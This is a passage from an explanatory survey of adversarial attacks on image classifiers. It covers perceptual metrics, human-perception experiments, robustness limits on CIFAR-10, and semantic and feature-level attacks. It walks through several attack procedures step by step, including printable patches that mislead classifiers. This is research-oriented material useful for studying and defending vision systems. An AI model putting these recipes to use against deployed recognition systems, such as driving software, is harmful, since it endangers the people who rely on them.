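$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\,w_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw})\,\big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. With every weight set to 1, a position contributes $2-2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists. That is 0 if the network responds to the same patterns in the same proportions, and 2 if it responds to entirely different ones.

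The weights come from people's judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a 64-by-64-pixel patch of a photograph with two distorted versions of it and asked which version was closer to the original, collecting about 484,000 judgements. In a second test, which produced about 29,000 judgements, people saw two patches for one second each and said whether they were the same. In the basic version of LPIPS, the network stays fixed and only the weights are learned. There are 1,472 weights for VGG, one of the networks the researchers used.

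People don't always agree on such questions, so the human score was 73.9%. The L2 norm scored 63.2% and SSIM 63.1%. Three classification networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% even without weights learned from human judgments, so the best of them closed about half the gap between the L2 norm and people. Networks with random parameters did little better than the older measures, which suggests the benefit comes largely from training.

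LPIPS is a problematic measure because a neural network computes it. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues called adversarial examples "particularly disappointing" because researchers were already using the internal values of networks to approximate perceptual distance. The static added to the panda is invisible, but it must change some of GoogLeNet's internal values considerably, since the label changes. A distance based on those values can therefore be large for two images that look identical.

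An attacker can also use the gradient of LPIPS to search for a plainly visible change that gets a low LPIPS score. Zhang and colleagues tested LPIPS on blurring, noise, warping and the output of image-processing programs, none of which had been chosen to produce a misleading score. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for using LPIPS to judge image quality than for using it to limit an attacker's changes, including in adversarial training.

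### Brief glimpses

So far, "imperceptible" has meant that people can't tell two images apart. But a change people don't notice could still influence them. If it pushed them towards the same wrong answer as the network, human and machine vision would differ less than they appear to.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) chose conditions that would reveal even a weak influence on human viewers. They gave each of ten networks an extra layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from its centre, then computed image changes that fooled all ten at once. Then 38 people saw each image on a screen for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a rapid series of random patterns that interrupted further processing. They pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

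Elsayed and colleagues did not try to make their changes imperceptible. Each change could alter pixel values by up to 32 out of 255, which was enough for people to notice on the screen but too little to change how someone with time to look would categorize the image. As a control, they turned each change upside down before adding it to the image. It was still the same size but no longer matched the picture underneath, and it altered the answers of two other networks on fewer than 1.5% of images.

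People made more mistakes with the upright changes than with the inverted ones. The difference was clear for cats and dogs and for broccoli and cabbage, but borderline for spiders and snakes. In another part of the experiment, neither of the answers offered was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog", this time by up to 40 out of 255, and have to choose between dog and cat. More than half the time they picked the class the attacker wanted, so the changes did more than make the images harder to see.

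Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report that the mean error rate was higher with the upright changes than in the control, by 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Their experiment had the same design and the same number of people for each pair of classes, so it is probably the same data and not an independent replication. Some of the difference may simply be because the upright changes covered parts of the picture that people needed to see. When 50 other people compared cats and dogs with no time limit, they still made errors on 13.5% of the altered images, against 8.9% of the controls.

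Such an experiment might fool people, or it might change what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues answered that people with unlimited time generally still give the original label. This answer treats careful viewing as the standard and a quick glance as fallible. If an attack changed careful viewers' labels too, those labels alone could not show whether it had fooled people or changed what the picture shows.

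### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to predict a network's mistakes. In their first experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns that meant nothing to most viewers but which AlexNet labelled as familiar objects, such as "bagel". Given the network's label and a random alternative, people chose the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The results were similar when people were asked "What is this?" and given 48 possible answers. People's choices matched the network's at above-chance rates for 81% of the patterns.

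We can learn little about near-invisible changes from these images, though. An orange-yellow blob looks somewhat like a bagel, and colour alone may rule out many alternatives. Zhou and Firestone partly addressed this by having people choose between the network's top two labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People favoured the network's first choice for 71% of the patterns.

In another of their experiments, people saw altered handwritten digits and guessed which wrong digit the network had reported. The guesses matched the network's answer more often than chance for 73% of the images. But the alterations affected up to 14% of the pixels and often covered important parts of the digit, so people could see them and make an informed guess.

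*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes even the broader finding. It reports that agreement between people and networks was weak and varied greatly across people and images. In five experiments that controlled for factors such as the choice of images and the available answers, agreement fell to near chance. People seldom agreed with the network when several answers shared an obvious feature with the image, such as its colour.

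### Small changes with unlimited time

The best evidence on truly small changes comes from the later experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues. They limited the changes to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255, which covers the sizes common in attack research, and let people look at the images for as long as they liked. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments.

In one experiment, people saw two versions of the same photograph side by side. For example, both might show an omelette, with one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The experimenters asked which picture looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and which looked more like a truck in others. Someone who simply preferred the clearer or more distorted picture would choose the same one both times, but people's choices changed with the question, in the direction the networks predicted.

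Across all sizes of change, the bias in this experiment was 5 to 7 percentage points above chance (95% confidence interval). Even when changes were limited to 2 out of 255, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A network not used to create the changes chose it on 85.3%.

People can produce a result of 52% without seeing a cat in the omelette. We would expect that result if the change decided the answer on 4% of trials and people guessed on the other 96%, since $0.04+0.96\times 0.5=0.52$. For the network, the same calculation gives about 71% of trials. Veerabadran and colleagues also asked participants to label single altered images, and the participants made relatively few mistakes even at a limit of 16. The changes statistically biased people's forced choices but usually did not change the category they perceived.

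This bias matters for theories of vision because it means some of the patterns that networks respond to also affect people. It hardly affects whether researchers can reuse the original label, since people seldom change the label. Both this team and Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could make a politician's photograph look more trustworthy in this way, but neither tested it.

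People's reactions also depend on the network the attacker used. When Veerabadran and colleagues created changes with two kinds of network, people favoured those from the one that relied more on shape and less on texture. Those changes tended to follow the edges of objects. Gaziv and colleagues (2023) found a stronger effect with networks first made robust. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes Gaziv and colleagues as having shown that changes with a small L2 norm, of a kind often described as mostly unnoticeable, can fool people on high-resolution ImageNet photographs. People may fail to find the correct category even with extra time.

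If careful viewers no longer give an image its original label, the change isn't label-preserving by the usual definition, however small its norm. Such a change in labeling is different from a slight bias in a forced choice.

### When the picture no longer fits its label

Bartoldson and colleagues found many such pictures in the standard CIFAR-10 test, which lets an attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. They wanted to know why the best robust accuracy on these small images had stalled at about 71%, and whether larger networks and more training images would solve the problem.

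They trained networks of eight sizes on attacked images, using up to 100 million synthetic pictures, and fitted a formula to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, it has the form

$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E ,$$

where $L$ is the loss under attack, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but $E$ remains. Converted into accuracy, the prediction levels off near 90%. Even reaching human performance by size alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which they put at about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end processors.

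Their best network reached a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, mislabelling 2,629 of the 10,000 attacked test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures, then labelled those images. The three people later labelled the original versions too. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images, so they can't have made all their mistakes just because objects are hard to recognise in tiny photographs.

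Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people had labelled it correctly, or if one had done so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, and the images seemed to show an object of the wrong class. The rest had become ambiguous and showed no clear object.

To estimate human accuracy on the whole test, they assumed people would correctly label all 7,371 images the network got right. Adding the average number the three people got right among the other images gives 90.46%. This is one estimate from three people who knew the project, so only the formula's prediction can be said to level off. The two figures are close, but the formula extrapolates far beyond any network they trained, so part of the match could be luck.

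### Why 100% is the wrong target

Robust accuracy counts any prediction that differs from the original label as an error. Suppose some change within the limit alters the category people would assign for a share $q$ of the test images. A model that always agreed with people would be marked wrong on those images, so its robust accuracy could be at most $1-q$, apart from lucky guesses on ambiguous pictures.

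If the 727 judgements are correct, $q$ is at least 7.27%, and such a model could score at most 92.73%. The ceiling may be lower still, because AutoAttack searched for changes that fooled one network, and an attack aimed at people might spoil other images. A model that scored 100% would have a different fault, because it would have to keep answering "horse" after the picture had come to look like something else.

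Invalid images don't explain most of the network's mistakes. After Bartoldson and colleagues removed them, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, while the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%, so the network remained about 17 percentage points behind. Invalid images also can't explain an undefended network's score of 0%, since people with enough time still recognise most of the images that fool such networks.

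The exact ceiling applies to CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255. A smaller limit would leave fewer invalid images, and larger photographs might give different results. Even on CIFAR-10, dropping the 727 images wouldn't fix the test permanently, because AutoAttack changes the images differently for each network and someone would have to check the new versions too. Bartoldson and colleagues would prefer attacks that produce only valid images. That would require a program that can recognise when a picture still fits its label, which is the task the attacked classifier is failing at.

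## When a change counts as semantic

Limiting the norm of a pixel change doesn't guarantee that a picture keeps its label, and it rules out many changes that would preserve the label. Some researchers therefore drop the norm and try to restrict changes by their meaning instead. They call their attacks semantic, as opposed to pixel-level, but this distinction combines three questions: which numbers the attacker adjusts, whether people can see the result, and whether a person can describe the change. The answers to all three point to a pixel-level attack for the panda with added static and a semantic one for the panda with brown fur, but in other cases the answers conflict.

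| Image | What the attacker adjusts | Can people see the change? | Can a person describe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph with a square of coloured static on it | Pixel values inside the square | Yes | Only as "static" |
| A photograph altered very slightly through a generator's latent representation | Latent values | No | No |
| A photograph with all its colours shifted | One number for hue, one for saturation | Yes, unless the shift is tiny | Yes |
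| A rotated photograph | One angle | Yes, beyond a few degrees | Yes |
| An ordinary photograph that the model misreads | Nothing | There is no change | There is no change |

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) count even an invisible change as semantic if the attacker used semantic information to make it. The third question is more useful for learning from an attack or guarding against it, because people can look out for a change they can describe, repeat it on other pictures, or paint it on a real object, regardless of which numbers the attacker adjusted. By that test, a change is semantic if people can describe it, so the invisible latent change doesn't qualify.

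The square of static fails the test too, because nobody could make a working copy from a description. A patch that shows something recognisable would pass, and attackers can make one with an image generator. Rotation passes easily, although it changes only the camera's position. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) object in *Semantic Adversarial Examples* that rotated pictures may look unnatural because of their black borders and tilted objects, but this objection is about realism, not about whether the change is semantic.

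A model can misclassify an unaltered photograph. Hosseini and Poovendran call such a photograph an adversarial example with zero perturbation. Under the broader definition that Gilmer and colleagues use, it counts as an adversarial example only if an attacker chose it because the model misclassifies it.

### A general form for both kinds of attack

A pixel-level attack adds a change $\delta$ to the image $x$. A semantic attack replaces $x+\delta$ with $T(x,a)$, where $T$ is a program that transforms the image and $a$ is a list of settings, such as an angle or the amount of fog. The attacker looks for settings that satisfy

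$$a\in A,\qquad F\big(T(x,a)\big)\neq y,\qquad H\big(T(x,a)\big)=y .$$

Here $A$ is the set of settings the attacker may use, $F$ gives the model's label, $H$ gives the label people would choose, and $y$ is the original label. For an attack through an image generator, $G(z+\delta)$ replaces $T(x,a)$ and $\delta$ replaces $a$.

Pixel-level attacks are a special case in which $T(x,a)=x+a$ and $A$ contains every change whose norm is below a given limit. If that limit is small enough, the condition on $H$ holds automatically, but limits on other transformations usually don't guarantee it. Rotating an image by up to 30 degrees keeps a car recognisable but may make a handwritten digit ambiguous, and a limit on latent values has no obvious meaning for a viewer.

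The number of settings an attacker can change affects how strong an attack can be. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) extends the linear explanation of adversarial examples to generators. If the classifier's score depends almost linearly on $m$ latent values, moving each by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the score in proportion to $\varepsilon m$. A colour shift has only two settings, so at least one of them must have a large effect by itself for the attack to work.

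### Colour and texture

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack needs no gradient and very little code:

1. Convert every pixel from red, green and blue values to hue (its position on the colour wheel), saturation (how colourful it is) and value (the largest of the three original numbers, a measure of brightness).
2. Choose a random hue shift and apply it to every pixel, wrapping round at the end of the wheel.
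3. Choose a random saturation shift and apply that to every pixel too. It is zero on the first try, and its permitted range widens with each further try.
4. Leave the value unchanged, convert the picture back, and show it to the classifier. Stop at the first wrong label or after 1,000 tries.

An orange-brown pixel might have red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. Moving its hue a third of the way round the color wheel gives 0.2, 0.8 and 0.4, a green with the same brightness value. The red value changes by 0.6, about 19 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, but the edges between light and dark areas stay in place.

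On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 93.6% to 5.7%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist small pixel changes did little better, at 8.4%. Another VGG16, trained on colour-shifted pictures as well as ordinary ones, was still 69.1% accurate.

The attack relies on the finding that people name objects by shape more than by colour. This is reasonable for CIFAR-10, since a green horse is still a horse and cars come in many colours. It is less reasonable for classes that colour helps to define. People may call a lemon that has been recoloured green a lime, and "lime" would then be a correct label for the classifier to give.

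*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) uses a colourisation network to make colours more natural. The network adds plausible colours to black-and-white photographs and accepts colour samples from the user as hints.

1. Sort the pixels of the original photograph into eight groups by colour.
2. Use the network to find the groups whose colour it predicts most confidently. Roads are nearly always grey, whereas an umbrella could be any colour.
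3. Take 50 colour samples from the four most predictable groups and give them to the network, together with a black-and-white copy of the photograph. The samples help to keep the road grey.
4. Adjust the samples and their positions along the gradient until the classifier reports the target class.

Too few samples allow strange colours, while too many make it hard for the search to match them all and still fool the classifier.

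The same team's texture attack starts by finding a picture of the target class that resembles the victim photograph, as measured by a network's internal values. It then minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{texture}}+\beta\,L_{\text{target}},\qquad \alpha=250,\quad \beta=0.001 .$$

The first term measures how much the two pictures differ in which visual patterns tend to occur together, a common way to describe texture. The second is the loss for the target class. The attacker stops after 14 small steps because a longer search makes the photograph look more like a painting.

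This attack adjusts the victim image's pixels directly, without a generator. Bhattad and colleagues also describe its changes as imperceptible, despite their large norm. The texture term is the basis for calling the attack semantic, but a viewer couldn't describe changes that are imperceptible.

Both attacks reached the target class on 98% to 100% of photographs when the attacker had the classifier's parameters. Bhattad and colleagues also tried the random colour shift on ImageNet photographs, where it reached a chosen target only 1.2% of the time. Because the colour shift has just two settings, an attacker using it can often get some wrong label but can rarely choose which one.

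### Faces, scenes and pictures made from scratch

Colour and texture changes can be made to almost any photograph, but *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses controls specific to faces. Its generators take a photograph and a list of attributes, such as glasses, age or nose shape, and are designed to redraw the face with those attributes while keeping everything else the same. The attacker feeds the redrawn face to the classifier, computes the gradient back through the classifier and generator, and updates only the attribute values.

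The tested classifier labelled faces as male or female, with 99.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs. On 500 attacked photographs, its accuracy fell to 52% when the attacker could change only glasses, 35% when only age, and 14% when only nose shape. When the attacker could change three attributes at once, accuracy fell to between 1% and 3%. Choosing the worst of ten random settings for the same sets of attributes left accuracy at 81% or higher, so using the gradient to choose the settings made the attack more effective.

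With a second type of generator, an attacker who controlled five attributes reduced accuracy only to 70.4% by following the gradient, while the worst of ten random settings reduced it to 32.8%. One of the attributes was a moustache, which could also change people's answers.

An attacker can go further back and change the scene before any picture exists. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020), in *SADA*, placed three-dimensional models of 12 kinds of object, such as trucks and bicycles, in a simulated street. Eight settings controlled each picture, including the camera's distance and angle and the direction of the light. They had no gradient for the simulator, so they worked by sampling:

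1. Draw 20,000 random lists of settings for each kind of object, and make a picture from each.
2. Keep the 100 lists that gave YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, the least confidence in the correct class.
3. Train a generative adversarial network on those 100 lists. It produces new lists of settings instead of images.
4. Add its output to the original pool and repeat.

The detector counted as fooled if its confidence in the correct class was 30% or less. That happened for 80.5% of the new settings, compared with 45.7% of random ones. Views from above, towards the front or rear, were the hardest for the detector. In a driving simulator, the same method showed that a self-driving program was very sensitive to the height and tilt of its camera and hardly affected by weather.

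Song and colleagues did without an original picture altogether. They trained a generator $G(z,y)$ that draws an image of class $y$ from random numbers $z$. Starting from a random $z^0$, the attack looks for a nearby $z$ that minimises

$$-\log f\big(t\mid G(z,y)\big)\;+\;\lambda_1\,d(z,z^0)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c\big(y\mid G(z,y)\big).$$

The first term is small when the attacked classifier $f$ gives the target class $t$ a high probability. In the second term, $d$ penalises latent values that move more than a set amount from their starting point, so that different starting points lead to different images. The third term is small when a second classifier, $c$, still recognises the intended class.

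On handwritten digits, this attack fooled the robust network of Mądry and colleagues in 85.2% of attempts, compared with 10.4% for the best published pixel-level attack at the time. It also fooled a model for which a mathematical proof guarantees that pixel changes of up to 0.1 can succeed on at most 5.8% of images. Song and colleagues point out that the proof remains correct because it doesn't cover newly drawn digits.

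### Diffusion models and written instructions

The generators available in 2018 could produce digits and small faces but did poorly on images as varied as ImageNet's. Diffusion models have largely solved this problem. They start from random noise and remove it over many steps until a picture appears, so an attacker can intervene at many points.

Wang and colleagues first run this process backwards, turning a photograph into a latent representation as large as the image itself. They then adjust the latent values, the model's parameters or both to change the classifier's output as much as possible while keeping LPIPS, the learned measure of visual difference, low. A faster version copies part of another photograph's latent representation into the first, choosing the area that matters most to the classifier. They report success rates of about 100% in several settings, on photographs of faces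 and animals.

Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, start from probability. They give every possible altered picture $x'$ a probability

$$p(x')\;\propto\;e^{-c\,L(x')}\times p_{\text{near}}(x'\mid x),$$

where $L$ is the loss for the target class, $c$ sets the strength of the attack, and $p_{\text{near}}$ is high for pictures that resemble the original. If $p_{\text{near}}$ is a bell curve centred on the original image, this amounts to an ordinary attack with a penalty on the squared L2 norm. A norm is therefore already a theory of which pictures mean the same thing, just a crude one.

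They replace the bell curve with a generative model trained on the image in question. For a handwritten digit, they train the model on shifted, rotated and warped copies, which they consider to have the same meaning. For an ImageNet photograph, they fine-tune an existing diffusion model on that single picture. Each denoising step also moves the image slightly in the direction that lowers $L$. The main drawback is the time this takes, because every photograph needs its own round of training.

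A written instruction can replace the original photograph. In Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, the attacker writes something like "Realistic image of boat, specifically, canoe" and wants a picture that fits the words but that a classifier doesn't recognise as a boat. (An attacker could also leave the generator alone and search over the wording.)

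An obvious approach is to follow the classifier's gradient back through every step of the diffusion model. This is slow, and it can fail in a way that is hard to detect. The search may find latent values that stop the generator from drawing what the instruction describes. If the instruction specifies a canoe and the image doesn't contain one, the classifier is right not to label it a canoe.

Hu and colleagues avoid the long chain as follows:

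1. Pause at an unfinished, noisy picture and use up to four large steps to make a rough guess at the final image.
2. Show the guess to the classifier and adjust the noisy picture to make a wrong answer more likely.
3. Take one normal noise-removal step, then repeat.
4. Alongside, produce a harmless twin from the same starting point without the attack, and keep the two pictures within a fixed L2 distance of each other.

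A viewer can often describe the resulting changes, for example as fog around a castle or different light on a jellyfish. Step 4 also reintroduces a norm, but it measures the distance to a generated counterpart instead of a photograph.

### Who decides the label

All these methods must show that people would still give the picture its intended label. The evidence for that varies a great deal.

| Method | Evidence that the picture looks real | Evidence that it keeps its label |
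|---|---|---|
| Colour shift (Hosseini and Poovendran) | Sample pictures | The general finding that people go by shape |
| Colour and texture (Bhattad and colleagues) | 598 people compared altered and original photographs | None from the 598 people, who judged only realism |
| Face attributes (Joshi and colleagues) | The generator's training on real faces | The generator's training to leave other features alone |
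| Scene settings (Hamdi and colleagues) | Limits on the simulator's settings | The simulator's record of which object it used |
| From scratch (Song and colleagues) | People compared generated and real digits | Five people labelled each image, and the majority decided |
| Model trained on one image (Zhang, Zhang and Wischik) | People compared 1,000 altered photographs per method with the originals | Five people labelled 1,800 altered digits per method |
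| Written instruction (Hu and colleagues) | Automatic similarity and quality scores | A similar harmless twin that the classifier labels correctly |

The study by Song and colleagues shows why people need to check the images. For each of two models with proofs of robustness, they generated 10,000 digits meant to fool it. The model's answer always differed from the digit the generator was supposed to draw, so an automated count puts the attack's success rate at 100%. But people agreed with the intended label for only 86.6% of the digits in one set and 88.8% in the other. For images meant to show a 1, they agreed on just 48.3% and 57.3%. The same kind of vote was right on 99.6% of ordinary handwritten digits, so careless voting can't explain the gap.

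Suppose a generator draws the wrong digit 1% of the time, and the classifier misreads 1% of the correctly drawn digits but reads every other image as people do. Out of 10,000 images, 100 show the wrong digit, so the classifier disagrees with the intended label on all of them. It also misreads 99 of the 9,900 correct ones. An attacker who keeps every disagreement collects 199 apparent successes, about half of which are the generator's mistakes.

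If the classifier misreads only 0.1% of correct digits, the generator's share of the errors rises to 91%. An unchecked success rate therefore becomes less informative as the classifier improves. A real attack searches for errors, so the proportions will differ, but it can exploit mistakes by either the generator or the classifier.

The second classifier in Song and colleagues' formula is meant to prevent this. *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that passing this classifier doesn't guarantee that a picture looks realistic to people, which is why the method still needs human judges. Like LPIPS, the classifier is a network that an attack can fool.

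Asking people whether a picture looks real doesn't show whether its label has stayed the same either. Bhattad and colleagues showed people an altered photograph beside its original for three seconds and asked which was realistic. People chose the altered one 42.7% to 47.6% of the time for colour attacks and 40.6% to 43.3% for texture attacks, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. An attack that replaced a cat with a realistic dog would do well on this test, even though it had changed the label.

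Realism scores also depend heavily on the test, so they shouldn't be compared across papers. Zhang, Zhang and Wischik asked people to pick out the computer-modified photograph. People wrongly chose the original 16.9% of the time for Bhattad and colleagues' colour attack, and between 25.4% and 31.2% of the time for Zhang, Zhang and Wischik's own method, with the lowest score at the strongest setting. The two studies used different photographs and questions, and Zhang, Zhang and Wischik were comparing a rival method with their own, so the gap between the studies' figures doesn't show which is right.

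Their experiment on digits is better designed. They tuned each attack until about 90% of its images kept their original label, so that no attack could have a higher success rate just by damaging more digits. They then compared how often the attacks fooled the robust network. Projected gradient descent succeeded 25.3% of the time and their own method 100%, partly because it discarded failed attempts. This kind of comparison needs a lot of human labelling, and they didn't repeat it on ImageNet.

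Hu and colleagues try to avoid human labelling with two rules. The first is to ignore near misses. If the instruction asks for a great white shark and the classifier answers "tiger shark", the attack has failed, because both are sharks. The second uses the harmless twin, and counts a success only if the classifier labels the twin correctly and misreads its adversarial partner:

$$\text{relative success}=\frac{\text{pairs with a correct twin and a fooled partner}}{\text{pairs with a correct twin}} .$$

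Relative success excludes pictures that the classifier would have misread without any attack. If the classifier recognises 80 of 100 unattacked twins and misreads the adversarial partners of 40 of those 80, relative success is 50%. Images made using one network had an average relative success of 47.9% across six networks when near misses didn't count as errors, and 62.0% with the ordinary ImageNet labels.

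However, the twin is only indirect evidence about its partner. A little fog leaves a castle visible and enough fog hides it, so someone still has to decide how much is too much. A high relative success rate can also apply to only a small share of the objects. When Hu and colleagues generated three-dimensional objects, relative success reached 92.2%, but that figure covers only the 21.5% of harmless objects that the classifier recognised.

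Similarly, a simulator's records establish that a scene contains a truck, but not whether a person could recognise the truck from above in poor light.

### Distribution shift and counterfactual explanations

A classifier often does worse when the pictures it meets in use differ from those in its training data, for instance because a camera sits higher or winter has come. Researchers call this distribution shift. Song and colleagues argue that pixel-level attacks and their own both exploit a form of it, since an attacked image comes from a different distribution than the training images. That may be so, but an attack adds a search for the worst case. With $\ell(a)$ equal to 1 if the model errs under settings $a$ and 0 otherwise, the two quantities are

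$$\text{shift: } \mathbb{E}_{a}\,[\ell(a)],\qquad\qquad \text{attack: } \max_{a\in A}\,\ell(a).$$

The colour experiment allows a rough comparison between random changes and an attack. A single random hue shift fooled VGG16 on a little over 14% of images, which is roughly what a batch of badly calibrated cameras might cause, while an attacker with 1,000 tries per image fooled it on nearly all of them. In the street scenes, random settings defeated the detector 45.7% of the time, so more than half of the attack's 80.5% success rate might have occurred without an attacker. Papers on semantic attacks should therefore report the error rate under random settings alongside the success rate, and many don't.

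Counterfactual explanations use almost the same search as adversarial attacks, but they alter an image to show what would change a model's prediction. If a model doesn't label a mole "harmless", a counterfactual might show the same mole with a smoother edge, to suggest that the edge influenced the prediction. People may well agree that the altered mole looks harmless, which doesn't weaken the explanation. An attack would fail in that case, because the model's new label would be correct.

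An altered picture can therefore be an attack or an explanation of the classifier's prediction, depending on what people see in it. If adding glasses changes a face classifier's answer, the picture is a successful attack and also suggests that the classifier relies on glasses. If adding a beard changes the answer, the picture may still explain the prediction, but it counts as an attack only if people would still give it the original label.

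## Feature-level attacks made with an image generator

A change that people can name, such as added glasses, may show what a classifier relies on. The main criticism of pixel-level perturbations in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) is that they give no such clue. The coloured noise added to the panda image, for example, proves that a network can fail, but people cannot use it to describe in general which inputs the network will get wrong.

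Feature-level attacks alter the internal values of an image generator so that a particular feature appears in the picture. A person must be able to describe the feature, and the attack must be robust, meaning that it still works on other images and under other viewing conditions. A description isn't much use without robustness. Suppose a brown tint makes a classifier mislabel one photograph of a panda. The tint may have worked only because of the bamboo in that photograph, in which case it would be wrong to conclude that brown fur confuses the classifier. If the tint works on hundreds of pandas, that conclusion is much safer.

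Some animals have deceptive markings that work in many settings and are easy to describe. The eye-like spots on a ringlet butterfly's wings startle many predators against many backgrounds. The mimic octopus copies the bands of a sea snake but not its shape. When Casper and colleagues gave a photograph of a mimic octopus to ResNet50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, it labelled the octopus a sea snake.

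The study first appeared in 2021, and the final version was published in 2022 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. A January 2022 draft, *One Thing to Fool them All* (Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman, 2022), gives some figures in more detail, including the 57% probability that the classifier assigned to "sea snake".

### Making the feature

Earlier attacks through generators, such as those on digits and faces, used small classifiers and simple pictures. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network that can draw all thousand ImageNet classes. Each of its layers outputs a block of numbers with a height, width and depth. Height and width correspond roughly to positions in the picture, and the depth consists of channels, each holding one value for every position. The attacker adds a learned change to one of these blocks and a slight change to BigGAN's input numbers.

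There are three main ways to get the resulting feature into a picture:

1. In a patch attack, the generator draws a small square picture, and a program pastes it onto a natural photograph. The patch covers a sixteenth of the photograph, or a quarter of its width and height.
2. In a region attack, the whole picture comes from the generator. The attacker picks a square of positions in one layer and replaces the values there in every channel. The later layers then turn the altered block into a picture. The attacker may replace an eighth of the block.
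3. A generalised patch starts as a region attack. The attacker subtracts the original picture from the attacked one, smooths the differences and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. This gives a cut-out of any shape, which a program can paste onto other photographs.

Patch attacks generally worked best. Casper and colleagues also tried a channel attack, which changes a quarter of the channels at every position, like changing only the red values of a photograph. It altered textures across the whole picture. Channel attacks on single images were very easy to make, but universal ones were difficult, so the team instead made changes that work on any generated picture of one class.

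In every case the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\tau,l}\Big[L_{\text{target}}\big(C(A(x,\delta,\tau,l)),\,t\big)+L_{\text{reg}}\big(A(x,\delta,\tau,l)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a randomly chosen source image, $\tau$ is a random transformation such as a blur or a rotation, and $l$ is a random position for the patch. $A$ combines these with $\delta$ to make the attacked image. $C$ is the attacked classifier, and $t$ is the target class. $L_{\text{target}}$ is the negative logarithm of the classifier's confidence in the target class, so a confidence of 97% gives a loss of 0.03 and a confidence of 0.24% gives a loss of 6.0.

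The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over source images, transformations and positions. The attacker controls none of these, so a change that exploits a quirk of one photograph barely improves the average. This averaging makes the attacks universal. It also prepares patches for printing, because their transformations include colour shifts, noise and changes of perspective that imitate the effects of photographing a printed picture. Region attacks and generalised patches undergo only blurring and mirror reflection, with an extra penalty on their LPIPS distance from the original.

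### Disguising the feature

Casper and colleagues look for disguised features, which are visible but resemble something other than the target class. If the generator simply drew a fly, the label "fly" would hardly be a mistake. The researchers' main aim is to help people learn which realistic features could mislead the model, rather than to deceive people.

The second part of the objective encourages disguise:

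$$L_{\text{reg}}(a)=\lambda_1\,TV(a)+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{fake}}\big[D(P(a))\big]+\lambda_3\,H\big[C'(P(a))\big]-\lambda_4\,L_{\text{target}}\big[C'(P(a)),\,t\big].$$

$P(a)$ is the patch taken from the attacked image $a$ and resized so that other networks can process it without the rest of the image. The weights $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_4$ set the importance of each term.

- $TV$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of ten pixels that alternate between black and white has nine differences of 1, while a row with five black pixels followed by five white ones has only one. Lowering this term removes static. All the attacks use it, disguised or not.
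- $D$ is BigGAN's discriminator, the network that learned to tell generated pictures from real photographs. $L_{\text{fake}}$ is large when $D$ classifies the patch as fake, so lowering it should make the patch look more realistic.
- $H$ is the entropy of a second classifier, $C'$. It is zero if $C'$ puts all its confidence in one class, and about 6.9 if it spreads its confidence evenly over a thousand. Lowering it favours a patch that looks clearly like one thing. Nobody picks the disguise in advance, so the search may arrive at a crane or an owl.
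- The last term has a minus sign, so the search gains by making $C'$ less confident that the patch shows the target class.

For $C'$, the team used two adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, which made the patches easier to interpret. This agrees with the evidence described earlier that changes made with robust networks affect people more.

The patch must make $C$ report the target class without making $C'$ do so. These requirements are compatible because the networks differ, and because $C'$ receives the patch alone while $C$ receives it as a small part of a photograph. In an example from the draft, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of jeans correctly with 98% confidence, and a patch showing an owl as "great grey owl" with 81% confidence. When the team placed a printed copy of the patch beside the jeans and photographed them together, ResNet50 labelled the photograph "loggerhead turtle"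 with 93% confidence.

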